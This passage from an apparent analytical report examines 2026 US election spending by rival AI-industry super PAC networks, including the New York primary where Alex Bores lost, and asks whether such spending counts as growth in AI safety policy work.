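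Leading the Future's most expensive general election race was the Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee that they will vote as donors want. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his victory.

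### The New York primary

Bores lost the 23 June Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The primary is the best single test of whether AI money decided races, because both networks spent heavily on it, whereas elsewhere they mostly spent on different races.

Think Big spent about $8 million against him. Its early advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the US immigration enforcement agency. Later ones pointed out that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, had spent $100,000 to help him in 2022. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and its advertisements praised the RAISE Act.

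Another super PAC, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million on Bores. Its two largest supporters were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both worked on AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The AI networks therefore spent about twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million but barely change the ratio. Spending on the race made up 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

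This is strong evidence against the idea that the side with more AI money wins, but it doesn't show that the money had no effect. Attacks may work better than praise, and Bores might have finished further behind without the help. The help also had a drawback, because his opponents could accuse him of depending on billionaires. The comparison leaves out the candidates' own campaigns and other outside groups, which may have favoured Lasher.

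Outside spending was also a weak predictor of who won across the whole election. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* finds that 54% of outside money in primaries supported the eventual nominee, not much better than chance. In general elections, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but only 44% of the money went to winners because some of the largest sums supported Republicans who lost.

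Leading the Future meant Bores's defeat to warn other politicians, but it is doubtful that the warning worked. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Public First's $20 million surge came in the ten days around the vote, and its organisers attributed it to a backlash against the industry's spending. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

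Wiener won his House race. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, a fifth of what it spent on Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, also won with the network's support. But neither race had a comparable fight between the two networks, so both are poor evidence of the spending's effect.

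### Is this growth in AI safety?

Public First's campaign spending counts as AI safety policy work, but Leading the Future's does not, because that network campaigns against most of the rules that safety groups want. A total for "AI election spending" would therefore combine two opposing sides.

Public First can reasonably be considered part of the AI safety field. Its aims include state safety laws and protection against AI-enabled biological weapons, and AI safety funders worry about the same dangers. Some of its donors are well-known safety researchers. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave to both its Republican and Democratic super PACs.

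A memo from Public First Action and its committees sets goals for 2027 and the 2028 elections, including a federal AI law that leaves states free to write their own rules (*Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026)). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, began a $1.1 million research project after the vote (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

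The main objection is that a company with a commercial interest paid for much of this spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as one industry's attempt to shape its own regulation, and puts the gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million. Anthropic had already said that the rules it supports mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is true of the disclosure rules, although export controls would also hurt its Chinese competitors. The objection applies less clearly to the $60 million or more from other donors, but most of them are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their motives.

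The advertisements are an even weaker kind of growth, because a television advertisement leaves nothing behind after the election, unlike a think tank, whose staff can work on the next bill. Most of the advertisements also did not mention AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, simply quoted Donald Trump's praise of her.

If 10% of the $63 million went to staff, it would pay for about 40 people for a year at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee, or 8% of McAleese's non-technical total. The rest would add to policy spending but not to the field's headcount. The fairest approach is to count the election money as policy spending for 2026, list it separately from grants, and leave it out of the headcount until the new groups publish their staff numbers.

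Anthropic's $40 million is more likely to be lasting growth because Public First Action could not spend it on election campaigns. The group has to use it for public education and policy work, which need staff between elections.

It is harder to tell whether the money would otherwise have gone to research. Direct donations from Anthropic and OpenAI staff come to about $1.2 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety in 2025. The anonymous gifts could matter much more. If half of the $60 million from other donors would otherwise have gone to technical research, that research lost $30 million, about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's technical commitments for 2025.
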